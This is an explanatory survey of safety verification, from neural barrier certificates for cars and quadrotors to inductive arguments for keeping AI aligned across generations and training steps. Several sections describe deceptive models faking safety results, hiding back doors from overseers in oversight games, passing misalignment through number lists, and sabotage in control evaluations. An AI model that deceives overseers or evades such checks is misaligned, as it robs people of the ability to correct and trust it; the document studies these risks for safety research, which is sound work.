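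### Cars, carts and quadrotors

Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues gave an early safety proof for a learned controller in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018). They modelled a car following a straight path at constant speed, steered by a neural network with one hidden layer. The model tracked only the car's distance from the path and its angle to it. They proved that a car starting within 1 unit of the path and about 11 degrees of its direction would never be more than 5 units away or turn nearly at right angles to the path.

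Tuncali and colleagues found candidate certificates by fitting a function to simulated drives, then checked them with dReal. This took between 32 and 746 seconds on average. The slowest case had 300 neurons, while a controller with 1,000 neurons took only 153 seconds. The simulations and dReal calculated some functions slightly differently, but this couldn't produce a false proof because the simulations only suggested candidates. However, they did have to assume that the controller in the actual car would calculate exactly as dReal did.

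The number of state variables can matter much more than the number of neurons. If a verifier splits the range of every variable in half, it has 4 boxes to check with two variables, but 4,096 with twelve. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) shows how steeply the amount of computation can rise. Its method trains each controller together with a Lyapunov function, which is similar to a barrier certificate except that its value has to keep falling as the machine moves. The falling value shows that the machine settles at its target as well as staying within limits.

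For systems with two variables, such as a pendulum, α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four variables, α,β-CROWN took about 21 hours. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, which has six, α,β-CROWN had proved after 58 hours only that the quadrotor would stay within a certain set of states, not that it would reach its target.

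There was no proof for a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, which has twelve variables. More than a million simulated flights reached the target, but a directed search still often found states where the Lyapunov condition failed. Those failures show that the certificate was wrong, but they don't show that the quadrotor would crash.

Some recent methods are designed to reduce the computation needed for verification. A ReLU network applies a different linear formula in each region of the state space, and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) finds that listing those regions takes most of the time. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) build the check into training. They pass whole sets of states through the certificate network and define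 the training loss so that a loss of zero proves that all three conditions hold.

On 13 test systems with up to nine variables, the new method took 0.5 to 19 seconds on average and succeeded from all ten random starting points. FOSSIL, an established tool for counterexample-guided synthesis, took 47.7 seconds on an eight-variable system that the new method verified in 1 second, though FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13. None of these systems had a learned controller. The new method also has no separate solver, so its results can be trusted only if the code that calculates the loss is correct.

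*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) covers by far the largest systems, including a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables that its method certified in 787 seconds. The method works only for monotone systems, in which raising any part of the state or the input never lowers any part of the next state. In a simple model of road traffic, for instance, adding cars now never reduces the number of cars a moment later.

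In a monotone system, the highest corner of a box of states gives the worst case for the whole box. If the state (1, 1) leads to (0.9, 0.8), then no state with both numbers at 1 or below can lead to a state with either number higher than in (0.9, 0.8). The method also requires that any state above an unsafe one is itself unsafe, as when the danger is too much traffic. Alavi and colleagues needed only 13,666 simulator queries for the oscillator network, while the two methods they compared theirs with either ran out of memory or found no answer in twelve hours. But they assume that the system is monotone and that the simulator is accurate, and the certificate may be false if either assumption is wrong.

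Other systems face random disturbances that no controller can fully overcome, so the certificate has to bound a probability. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers and certificates for four such systems, requiring a 95% probability of reaching the goal while avoiding the unsafe states.

### Two controllers that rely on each other

Verifying two six-variable machines separately would often take much less computation than verifying them together as one twelve-variable system. If the machines affect each other, though, each proof needs an assumption about the other machine.

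Suppose one controller is responsible for x and another for y, and their combined effect is

next x = 0.5x + 0.4y

next y = 0.4x + 0.5y

Both numbers start within 0.5 of zero and should stay within 1. If x and y are both within 1 at one step, both are within 0.9 at the next. Each bound depends on the bounds at the step before, so the argument isn't circular, even though x is safe only if y is safe and y is safe only if x is safe. If either number ever went above 1 in size, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both numbers would have been within 1 just before it, so neither could have gone beyond 0.9 at that step.

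This is circular assume-guarantee reasoning. In the 1990s, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out general conditions for using it soundly. The delay between assumption and conclusion is essential. Suppose instead that x always equals the present value of y, and y always equals the present value of x. Each is still within 1 if the other is, but both could be 5. Models 4 and 5, which audited each other in the earlier example, had the same problem.

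Circular reasoning also fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each goes through only after the other has gone. Each robot will eventually get through if the other does, yet both wait forever. Induction on time doesn't help, because there is no first moment at which the guarantee fails. At every moment, a robot might still go through later.

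Kenneth McMillan showed in 1999 that some circular arguments that something eventually happens are sound if each promise relies only on earlier promises. Suppose two servers take turns handling numbered requests, and each finishes a request once the other has finished the one before. The waiting isn't circular, because it leads back to request 1, which waits for nothing. At the doorway, one robot could break the circle by going through after ten seconds, whatever the other does.

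The proof could be split the same way for learned controllers. A solver would check that the network controlling x keeps x within its bound for every y between −1 and 1, without examining the network that controls y. But the proof must also cover combinations of x and y that never occur, so it may fail even when the pair of controllers is safe.

### Proofs from a network's internals

A general verifier treats a network as a long formula and uses no knowledge of what its parts do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) examines whether such knowledge can shorten proofs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour.

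Researchers trained small transformers, simple versions of the networks behind language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. They then proved a minimum for how often a model was right. Running every input always gives such a proof, but for four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes nearly 17 million runs. A researcher might find that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A proof could then check the attention for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers and the copying for each of the 64 numbers, and combine the results to cover every input.

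The explanation has the same role here as a candidate barrier certificate. A program uses it to calculate a bound from the actual weights, so a bad explanation gives a weak bound or a long proof, but not a false result. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations from any source.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding leads to shorter proofs, but also ran into a problem they call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for everything in the weights, and a proof has to allow for the worst effect the unexplained part could have. Suppose there are 100 unexplained effects, each of which can shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If their directions are random, they typically add up to a shift of about 0.1. But the proof has to allow for all 100 pointing the same way,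 which would shift the output by 1. With many layers, this allowance can grow until the bound is useless.

One suggestion for future work is to replace the worst case with a typical case. This would give better numbers but lose some of the protection a proof offers. If training produced a hidden fault that appears only on rare inputs, the unexplained effects might add together on exactly those inputs.

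The models in this work had one layer and lacked some standard parts of larger transformers. Their task, finding the largest of four numbers, also had an exact definition. A compact proof covers a model's overall accuracy, while a model that proves its answers must prove each one separately. Both approaches need a precise definition of a correct answer.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a family of methods that would extend this kind of verification to AI in general. A verifier would establish a quantitative guarantee that an AI system meets a safety specification, which states exactly what counts as safe. The guarantee would hold relative to a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. In the cart example, the verifier is whatever calculates the bounds and checks the three conditions, the specification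 is "x stays within 1", and the world model is the equation for the next x.

Critics of the proposal point out that nobody has a world model or a specification for most of what people want advanced AI to do. A proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Suppose the real cart's next position is 0.8x + u(x), but the engineers have written 0.5 instead of 0.8. The real cart's distance from the centre then grows by 10% at every step, and if it starts at 0.5 it falls off on the eighth. The proof contains no mistake, and a better solver wouldn't help because it would use the same wrong equation.

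Supporters can answer that a world model doesn't have to be perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues say that it need not be complete, that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the setting, and that it should overestimate the possible effects where feasible. In the cart example, the proof puts the next x within 0.8 and the limit is 1, so the safety guarantee still holds if something unexpected moves the cart by up to 0.2 at each step. The mistake in the equation can make the predicted position wrong by up to 0.3, which is more than that margin. But the engineers could design the controller to leave a wider margin, or measure the unexpected movement and stop the cart if it becomes too large.

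This answer works well for carts but less well for systems that deal with people. Suppose an assistant writes emails, and the specification is that no reader comes to harm. A world model that allows readers to do anything will include what they actually do, but no email is safe under that model, because some imaginable reader would react disastrously to it. A more useful model would have to limit how people might react, and nobody can guarantee that people will stay within those limits. Developers could instead prove something that holds however people behave, such as that the assistant never sends an email without approval. That proof would be useful, but it wouldn't prevent harm from an approved email.

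A solver can check a certificate from an untrusted source against an equation, but there is no similar way to prove that the equation matches the world. People can only test a world model by comparing its predictions with what happens. AI might help people write better world models, but a deceptive AI could prepare the model it writes for those tests.

Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a safety property about causing harm would need formal definitions of harm and causation. Even simpler rules are easy to get wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal rules usually have correct grammar but often have the wrong meaning. For example, "don't send an email without approval" might become a rule that every email must have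 an approval at some time, which an agent could follow by sending the email first and getting approval afterwards.

The survey finds that no current method is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while also leaving the agent useful. The most mature approach is runtime monitoring, in which a program checks an agent's actions as the agent works. It is the only approach the survey found in commercial use, but it gives guarantees for only one step or a few steps ahead.

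In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the unsafe actions didn't reliably make tasks end safely. An agent can take several acceptable steps and still reach a point where every way of finishing the task is unsafe. To prevent this, the monitor would have to reject any step that leads to such a point, even if the step itself is harmless. For the cart, the barrier certificate identifies the states from which the controller will always stay safe. Nobody has an equivalent for an agent working with people and ordinary software.

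## Does safety carry over from one generation of AI to the next?

Nobody has shown that safety reliably carries over from one generation of AI to the next, though two well-known plans depend on it. In iterated amplification, people use copies of a model they trust to train a slightly stronger model, then use that one to train the next. Under a more recent plan, people give models they trust the whole job of making later models safe. Both plans are inductions over generations and can work only if each generation corrects inherited mistakes faster than it adds new ones.

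### Building a judge out of small questions

Developers train a model by scoring its attempts, which is hard when nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one. A program can score a game of Go, but no one can reliably judge the plans for a complicated transit system by looking at them. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes judging such work in pieces. It assumes that a person can do very small tasks and split larger ones into parts. For example, someone defending a computer network might ask about attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, then how the two could combine.

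People first show a model how to do tiny tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Then they split slightly larger tasks into parts, have the model answer each part, and combine the answers. They train a new model on the combined answers so that it learns to do the larger tasks without splitting them up. Then they repeat the process with the new model and still larger tasks.

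Call the first model A[0] and the model after n rounds A[n]. The induction is as follows:

- Base case: people can check A[0] themselves, because its tasks are tiny.
- Inductive step: suppose A[n] is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want. A person with many copies of A[n] is then an aligned overseer who can do more than A[n] can alone. When this overseer trains A[n+1], the new model is aligned too.

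The inductive step assumes both that aligned parts make an aligned whole and that training passes alignment from the overseer to the new model.

OpenAI tried the method on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path between two points on a graph. A model that knows the best routes of up to four edges can find the best routes of up to eight by joining two shorter ones at each possible midpoint and keeping the shortest result. The trained models did about as well as models that learned directly from the right answers. But a simple program replaced the person, and every problem had an exact answer. The experiments therefore showed that abilities can build up this way, but didn't test whether alignment would survive.

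Earlier that year, in *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He listed several possible obstacles. Some kinds of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split up safely. Amplification might also magnify certain errors or fail to preserve corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it.

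The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for points about how hard it would be to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection to the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. Even if each small question is too short to mislead whoever answers it, a system that passes enough of them around can carry out any computation, as a computer does with very simple instructions. An attacker might therefore find an input that makes the whole system produce whatever the attacker wants, although no single answer looks wrong. Langlois credits William Saunders with the further point that nobody inside such a system sees enough of the input to notice the attack.

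### Good behaviour that comes from weakness

In *Disagreement with Paul*, Armstrong (2018) argues that good behaviour is the wrong property for this induction. A[n] may behave well only because it lacks the power to do harm, or because it hasn't thought of the harmful options. A[n+1] has more power and thinks of more options. For example, if an accounting model has never moved money without permission but had no access to the bank, its record is no evidence of how a successor with access would behave.

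Christiano told Armstrong that he meant something stronger by "alignment". An aligned model won't take unaligned actions, and it also assesses a more capable model in a way that preserves alignment, which includes how that model will assess its own successor, and so on. This is like replacing "x is never 7" with "x is even" in the proof about the counter. The stronger property makes the inductive step much easier, because a model that has it will approve only successors that have it too.

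The difficulty then moves to the base case. People have to know how A[0] acts, how it would judge a more capable model, and how that model would judge the next one. They can't test this directly, because the later models don't exist yet. Armstrong finds this property far less intuitive than niceness. An agent that had to prove this property of its successor would also run into the Löbian obstacle that tiling agents face, although people using amplification would accept good evidence instead of proof.

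Whatever property people choose, Armstrong expects one of four outcomes, and he thinks the last is less likely than the others:

- The property doesn't pass from one model to the next.
- It passes on, but only because it already contains everything people want from an AI. Anyone who could put that into the first model wouldn't need the induction.
- It passes on but is too narrow. "Never deletes its logs" might survive every generation without making any of them safe.
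- It passes on and gives a good result, but one or two steps would have been enough.

When Daniel Filan asked what the last outcome might look like, Armstrong imagined a goal that is good except for a few specific unsolved problems. People could build a few levels of more intelligent systems to solve those problems, using physical limits or limits on the systems' motives to keep them safe in the meantime.

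Rohin Shah replied that Armstrong would be right if each model simply maximised a fixed goal. Either the goal would be complete from the start, so that the induction added nothing, or it would be incomplete and things would go badly. But amplification could instead start with a model that tries to help people, is uncertain how best to do so, and therefore asks them and defers to their answers. Its successors could keep deferring for many generations while they learned what people want. In that case the induction would be useful, though Shah said only that this was plausible.

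Shah's property is a better candidate than most because deferring is easier to observe than having the right values. But Armstrong's objection still applies. A weak model may defer because it often gets stuck, and a stronger one may stop deferring once it can manage alone. Overseers would need to see the model defer when it was confident of its own answer and able to act on it.

### Handing over the work

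Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, plans for a stage at which AI models do most of the research at an AI company. He imagines a researcher who has to approve the results of 10,000 four-hour tasks every day. The researcher still approves the results, but wouldn't know if the models were faking their safety results. By then the company has in effect handed control to the models, whether or not it meant to. Clymer wants developers to prepare for this.

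He compares a handover with keeping people in charge, rather than with absolute safety. People leak secrets, make mistakes and might collude with a dangerous model. In his view, a handover improves safety if the models are more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable at everything the job requires. He calls a model trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour in use, in every way that matters for safety. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify than capability.

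Developers could ask one model, M1, to do all the remaining work up to safe superintelligence, or only to build a more capable M2 and hand over to that. Either job might contain years' worth of human work, and a test that long would be extremely expensive. Clymer therefore proposes that the models extend the testing themselves as their work gets harder. His induction is over time:

- Base case: at the handover, the models keep themselves safe as well as human overseers would.
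- Inductive step: if they do so at stage n, they also do so at stage n + 1.

The argument for the inductive step is that behaving safely includes trying to stay safe. To do this, the models would question one another, search for signs of deception and write harder tests. Clymer adds that this would work as well as human oversight only if the models didn't all tend to go wrong in the same circumstances. If they were copies of one model, a single philosophical idea might spread among them and change every copy's values, a change that a human overseer might have noticed and corrected.

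This condition matters a great deal because models from one company usually share much of their training data and could pass on a common flaw, as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor.

Clymer also describes an induction that doesn't require the models to be trustworthy. In a control evaluation, testers have a model attempt sabotage to find out whether the safeguards would stop it. Suppose the models run a sound evaluation at the start, and it shows that the safeguards are strong enough to force them to run another sound one at the next stage. This repeats until an evaluation fails, when the work stops and people step in. Clymer compares the models to people who could overthrow a hated dictator if they all acted at once but find it hard to coordinate. He calls the approach brittle, "like canceling out a flamethrower with an ice ray", and recommends it only as a backup.

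### Can trust pass up the chain?

In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could end up with a model whose arguments they were right to believe. People who can check a solution can train a model to find solutions, but if their checking has flaws, training will reward the model for exploiting those flaws. Suppose a foundation holds a mistaken view about when advanced AI will arrive, and its judges give prizes to essays that reassure it. Yudkowsky asked how the foundation could use such judges to train a model that would tell the foundation it was wrong.

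Clymer answered with a chain of simulations. Developers would train a model to do what Yudkowsky could do in three months. Copies of that model would build and check one that could do six months of his work, which would build one for twelve months, and so on up to many decades. Each model would differ only slightly from the one that checked it, so a sudden change for the worse would probably mean the new model had been deceptive during the checks. Clymer thinks people mostly need to prevent such deception in the early models, and that the later models can then take care of their own successors.

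Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train a model to simulate him without the model becoming dangerous. Clymer said the model might well become dangerous by default, but that researchers could study the problem and try to avoid it. Yudkowsky then asked whether the plan was for people with an IQ of 60 to control people with an IQ of 80, who would control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, until the first group was really in charge of a government. Clymer accepted this description if "creating" replaced "controlling". He agreed that the people at the start couldn't control the last model, which would be fully capable of disobeying them. He argued that they could still trust it because each model would have made a trustworthy successor.

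This distinction answers the complaint that a weak overseer can't restrain a strong model, because a trustworthy model doesn't need restraining. But the overseer still has to know that the model is trustworthy, so Yudkowsky's original question remains open.

Others in the discussion pressed this point. One asked what developers should do when they caught a model planning to deceive them, since training it to stop might only teach it to hide its plans better. Clymer suggested training against one detection tool and using a different one to check whether the deception was gone. His critic replied that developers usually wouldn't know whether they had fixed the model or just removed the warning sign, and Clymer agreed that this made the work tricky.

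Another critic objected to the chain of simulations itself, because some work has to happen in sequence, so ten people with three months each can't always do what one person can do in six. Clymer conceded that the chain was mainly an illustration. He expected developers to train the first trusted models largely on tasks with checkable answers, then fine-tune them on tasks that are harder to check. The critic asked why good results on checkable tasks should carry over to judging a successor, which is not easily checkable. Clymer answered that developers could look at how a model changes its mind when given new evidence. If it did so as sensibly as the most reasonable people, and wasn't badly misaligned, he would expect its views to improve with time about as much as theirs would.

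Another objection is that a model could be honest in every test and still lack the competence to make good moral judgements in situations it had never met. Similarly, a sincerely kind musician could do a terrible job of running an economy. Clymer replied that developers would test the models' skills separately, and that the models would follow instructions and wouldn't need to solve new moral problems in high-stakes settings. But the objection seems partly right, because models that take over building their successors will have to make many decisions without instructions.

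### Do errors shrink or grow?

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Gordon Seidoh Worley illustrated how the risk of losing alignment grows with the number of steps. If alignment has a 99.9% chance of surviving each step, it has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Smaller steps make each new model easier for its predecessor to judge, but taking smaller steps also means taking more of them, which creates more chances to fail.

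The chance that safety carries through the whole chain depends on the number of steps and the reliability of each. Clymer's simulations double in length each time, so 12 steps take them from three months of work to about a thousand years. If each step has a 99.9% chance of preserving safety, the whole chain has a 98.8% chance. At 95% a step, the chance falls to 54%. With so few steps, the reliability of each matters more than their number, and nobody knows what that reliability would be.

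Worley's calculation also treats a failure as permanent. Clymer, by contrast, compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push and is lost only if a push knocks it out. On this view, alignment can recover from a small failure if the models find and repair the damage.

We can describe both possibilities with one formula. Let e be the share of important decisions that a generation gets wrong. Suppose the next generation keeps c times that share and adds new errors of its own in 1% of decisions:

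e′ = c × e + 0.01

Suppose the error starts at zero, and each generation adds 1 percentage point to c times the error it inherits. If c is 0.5, half the inherited error disappears each time, and the total levels off at 2%. If c is 1, all of it carries over, and the total reaches 20% after 20 generations. If c is 1.1, the inherited error grows by a tenth each time, and the total reaches 57% after 20 generations. Clymer and his critics disagree mainly about whether c is below 1.

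Amplification can raise c, because an answer that depends on two smaller answers may be wrong whenever either of them is, so its error rate can be almost twice theirs. Checking lowers c. When a program computes permanents, the self-corrector removes nearly all the inherited error at each size, but nobody has a comparable corrector for judgements about safety.

The value of c may also depend on e, because an overseer that makes more mistakes is worse at finding them. Suppose c equals 5 × e, so that

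e′ = 5e² + 0.01

In an invented formula for how errors carry over between generations of AI, a first generation that is wrong 15% of the time leads to later ones that are wrong about 12%, 9%, 5%, 2% and 1% of the time. If the first generation is wrong 20% of the time, the later figures are 21%, 23%, 28%, 39% and 77%. When the starting error is below about 19%, each generation improves on the last until the error settles near 1%. These starting points form a basin of attraction, a region from which a process always moves towards the same end. If real models behave in a similar way, people need a first model that starts inside the basin, even if it is imperfect, and they need to know where the basin's edge is.

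### Is there a basin?

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* builds a plan around a "Basin of Good Deference", the set of AIs that are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The author is "pretty confident that something like this is real" but says that the situation is unclear and that getting into the basin might be very hard. It is also hard to train a model to make later handovers go well, because the task is open-ended and people can't check the results effectively.

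The plan mostly sets deception aside. It assumes that developers have separately dealt with models that scheme against them, which the author says is a large part of the difficulty. The argument therefore concerns honest models that might not be good enough at the job.

It also adds a reason why c might not stay below 1. The models would have limited time, because other companies, governments or terrorists might create dangers that only more capable AI could handle. Redwood Research calls the extra work needed to stay in the basin a tax. It might be negligible, or it might take ten times as much effort as improving the models' capabilities. Models that couldn't do this work in time would have to build successors they weren't sure of. The author guesses, without experimental evidence, that after a good start the models would have a better than 90% chance of coping with only a small or moderate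 lead over these dangers, such as one month.

The plan would make a good start more likely by handing over to models only slightly more capable than the job requires, since these are easier to oversee and less likely to be schemers. But starting with a weaker model also leaves more of the increase in capability to its successors.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that a capable AI could reason its way towards alignment. The AI would recognise that people had built it for a purpose and might have made mistakes. It would conclude that it ought to find out what they had intended and change itself to match. The post sets out three requirements for this: the AI has to be willing to change its goals, it has to care about what people want when it does, and the changes have to make overall progress towards alignment without taking it out of the basin.

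The post acknowledges that an AI has to be roughly aligned already in order to care about what people want, which limits what the argument can establish. A model might understand what its makers intended and not care about it, just as an employee can understand the company's mission statement without sharing its aims. More knowledge makes such a model better at predicting what people want, but doesn't by itself bring it into the basin.

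### Weak supervisors and strong students

Experiments can measure how much error a student inherits, at least on tasks where researchers know the answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) used small language models to stand in for human overseers and GPT-4 for a more capable successor. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. Then they trained the large model on those labels. If the large model had simply copied its supervisor, it would have learned the mistakes too.

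The student model did better than its weaker supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured how much of the gap between weak and strong performance the student closed, a score that Anthropic later used for its Claude agents. When the smallest supervisor taught the largest student standard language tasks, the student closed a median of about 25% of the gap. The median rose to nearly 80% when they also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the supervisor disagreed.

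Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 90% of the time with correct labels. Closing 80% of that gap makes the student right 84% of the time. Errors fall from 40% to 16%, which corresponds to a c of 0.4. The large model could outperform its supervisor because it had already learned much of what it needed from its earlier training, and the labels mainly identified the task.

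The results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to an overseer's job. On this task, the student usually closed only about 10% of the gap. With the same starting figures, its accuracy would rise only from 60% to 63%.

Burns and colleagues also tried a chain, in which a small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still. This worked better than having the small model teach the largest one directly on chess puzzles, helped only a little on language tasks, and made no real difference in predicting people's preferences. This is some evidence that a chain of small steps can help, but it is weakest for predicting preferences, the task most like judging a successor. The experiments also included no supervisors that made errors deliberately and no students that tried to look better than they were.

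The Claude agents later scored much higher on their version of the problem, though not cleanly at production scale.

### When the stronger model tries to win

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens if the stronger model tries to defeat its overseer. They had language models of different abilities play oversight games against each other. In one game, the overseer had to spot a back door that the other model had hidden in some code. They used the results to give each model a rating for each role, on the Elo scale used for chess players. They then calculated how well nested oversight would work. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step.

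The Elo scale can illustrate why the number of steps matters. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. Suppose the overseer has the easier task, which gives it a 400-point advantage over a model of equal ability. Against a model whose ability is 400 points higher, the overseer wins half the time. An intermediate model splits that gap into two steps of 200 points. The overseer then wins each step 76% of the time and both steps 58% of the time. The chance of winning every step falls to 52% with four steps and 31% with ten. Smaller steps are each easier to win, but with too many of them, the extra chances to fail outweigh that gain.

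For a general ability gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the back-door game and 9.4% in a war game. These rates are too low to accept for an important system, and the estimates were lower still for larger gaps.

These figures don't directly refute Clymer, because every stronger model in the games was trying to win, whereas a trustworthy successor wouldn't try to hide a back door. The games measure how much protection oversight gives if trust turns out to be misplaced, and in most of them it gives very little.

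### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

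The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers used a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, while the original model, before either round of training, never did. Neither a person nor an automated filter could have caught this by looking for harmful content, because the lists didn't contain any.

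The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the student starts with the same weights as the teacher did, a small enough training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

Good traits should pass on in this way as well as bad ones, so closely related models may inherit more of their predecessors' alignment than anyone deliberately taught them. But they can inherit flaws too, and the induction needs errors to shrink from one generation to the next. If one model writes training data for its successor, developers can reduce the risk by using models from different origins, for much the same reason that Wheeler used a second compiler, though they may lose some of the inherited good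 behaviour.

### Researchers that are models

The inductive step in Clymer's plan requires models that can find and repair faults in other models. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) argues that models can do the repairs. The failures its automated researchers had to fix were known in advance, so people can measure progress by comparing a model's behaviour before and after the repair. The results suggest that c could be low for faults that have already been identified.

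A model that checks its successor won't have a list of the successor's faults. It has to find them itself, and it may share some of them and not recognize them as faults. Planting faults could also help measure how well automated researchers do this, as long as they didn't know which models contained the planted faults.

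## Can training be checked step by step, before a model could deceive?

In principle, people could check a model throughout its training and correct it before it became deceptive. The argument for this is an induction over training steps. It needs two assumptions about how training changes a model, and nobody knows how to establish either. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, drafted the argument around 2020 under the name acceptability verification, and the unfinished draft came out in 2022.

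### Checking for something stricter than deception

Hubinger proposes that an overseer check during training for a condition stricter than not being deceptive, one that a model would break before it became deceptive. He thinks it is a mistake to look only for deception itself, because finding none shows only that the model isn't deceptive yet, and a deceptive model will try to hide its deception.

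His leading candidate was myopia, which means caring only about the present task. A deceptive model behaves well now so that it can do something else later. A model that marks essays and cares only about the essay in front of it doesn't care how training will change it later, so it has no reason to fake good behavior now.

The argument uses three statements about a model:

- S: the model is not catastrophic. Here, that means it isn't deceptive.
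- A: the model is acceptable, meaning that it meets the stricter condition.
- O: the overseer believes that the model is acceptable.

S asks for very little, since a model that did nothing at all would satisfy it. Hubinger leaves it to ordinary training to make the model useful. He then sets two requirements:

A → S

S ∧ O → A

The acceptability requirement, A → S, means that every acceptable model is non-catastrophic. The oversight requirement, S ∧ O → A, means that any non-catastrophic model the overseer approves is acceptable. The oversight requirement doesn't cover catastrophic models, so a catastrophic model could deceive the overseer every time without violating it.

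S, A and O can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations. The two requirements rule out three and leave five:

| Non-catastrophic (S) | Acceptable (A) | Overseer approves (O) | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | good |
| yes | yes | no | buffer |
| yes | no | no | buffer |
| no | no | no | danger, and the overseer objects |
| no | no | yes | danger, and the overseer is fooled |

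Models in the buffer zone are still safe but have failed the check, either because they are unacceptable or because the overseer wrongly judged them unacceptable.

### The induction over training steps

Hubinger adds three conditions about training itself:

- Safe initialization: the first model is not in the danger zone.
- The buffer condition: no single training step takes a model from the good zone to the danger zone.
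- The gradient condition: everywhere in the buffer zone, each training step takes the model further from the danger zone.

Let Mₙ be the model after n steps. The induction is then:

- Base case: M₀ is non-catastrophic, by safe initialization.
- Inductive step: suppose Mₙ is non-catastrophic. If the overseer approves Mₙ, the oversight requirement means that Mₙ really is acceptable. It is therefore in the good zone, and the buffer condition keeps Mₙ₊₁ out of danger. If the overseer doesn't approve Mₙ, it is in the buffer zone, and the gradient condition keeps Mₙ₊₁ out of danger.

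Either way, Mₙ₊₁ is non-catastrophic.

The induction hypothesis keeps this reasoning from being circular. People can rely on the overseer's approval only if the model isn't deceptive, which is also what they want the approval to tell them. But by the time the overseer examines Mₙ₊₁, the argument has already shown, from the check on Mₙ, that Mₙ₊₁ isn't deceptive. Each check depends on the one before it, back to M₀, much as the tests of a program for permanents go back to 1 × 1 matrices.

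This proof doesn't use the acceptability requirement, A → S, but the requirement makes the gradient condition more believable. Training is supposed to push models in the buffer zone towards acceptability, and if some acceptable models were catastrophic, that push could produce a catastrophic model.

### Putting the overseer's verdict into training

The gradient condition can hold only if the overseer's verdict affects what the model learns. Relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger developed from an idea of Paul Christiano's, is one way to do this. An adversary looks for situations in which the model would behave unacceptably, and training penalises the model when the adversary finds one.

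In ordinary adversarial training the adversary has to produce actual inputs, which isn't always possible. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw those factors. It could recognise them with one multiplication, but the adversary has no practical way to find them and put them in a test. In the relaxed version, the adversary only has to describe the situation ("an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048"), and the overseer judges what the model would do. The penalty is

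chance that the situation arises in use × chance that the model then behaves unacceptably

If the overseer puts these at 1% and 30%, the penalty is 0.003. Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of the model, with tools for examining the model's internals.

Good behaviour in training is weak evidence even when the model isn't deceptive. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on n training inputs and then meets m inputs of the same kind in use. Hubinger calculates that, if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable action in use is m/(m + n + 1). For a model that behaved acceptably on a million training inputs, the chance is about 0.1% over the next thousand inputs and about 50% over the next million.

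### Three paths into danger

The overseer examines one model at a time, but the buffer and gradient conditions apply to every model that training might pass through. The barrier certificate for the cart needed a similar guarantee, and an equation for the cart's next position made it possible to check the whole track. Nobody has an equation that relates a change in a network's weights to a change in its aims. Hubinger warns that a small step in the weights might be a large jump in behaviour. If the overseer checks only once every thousand steps, the buffer has to be at least a thousand steps wide.

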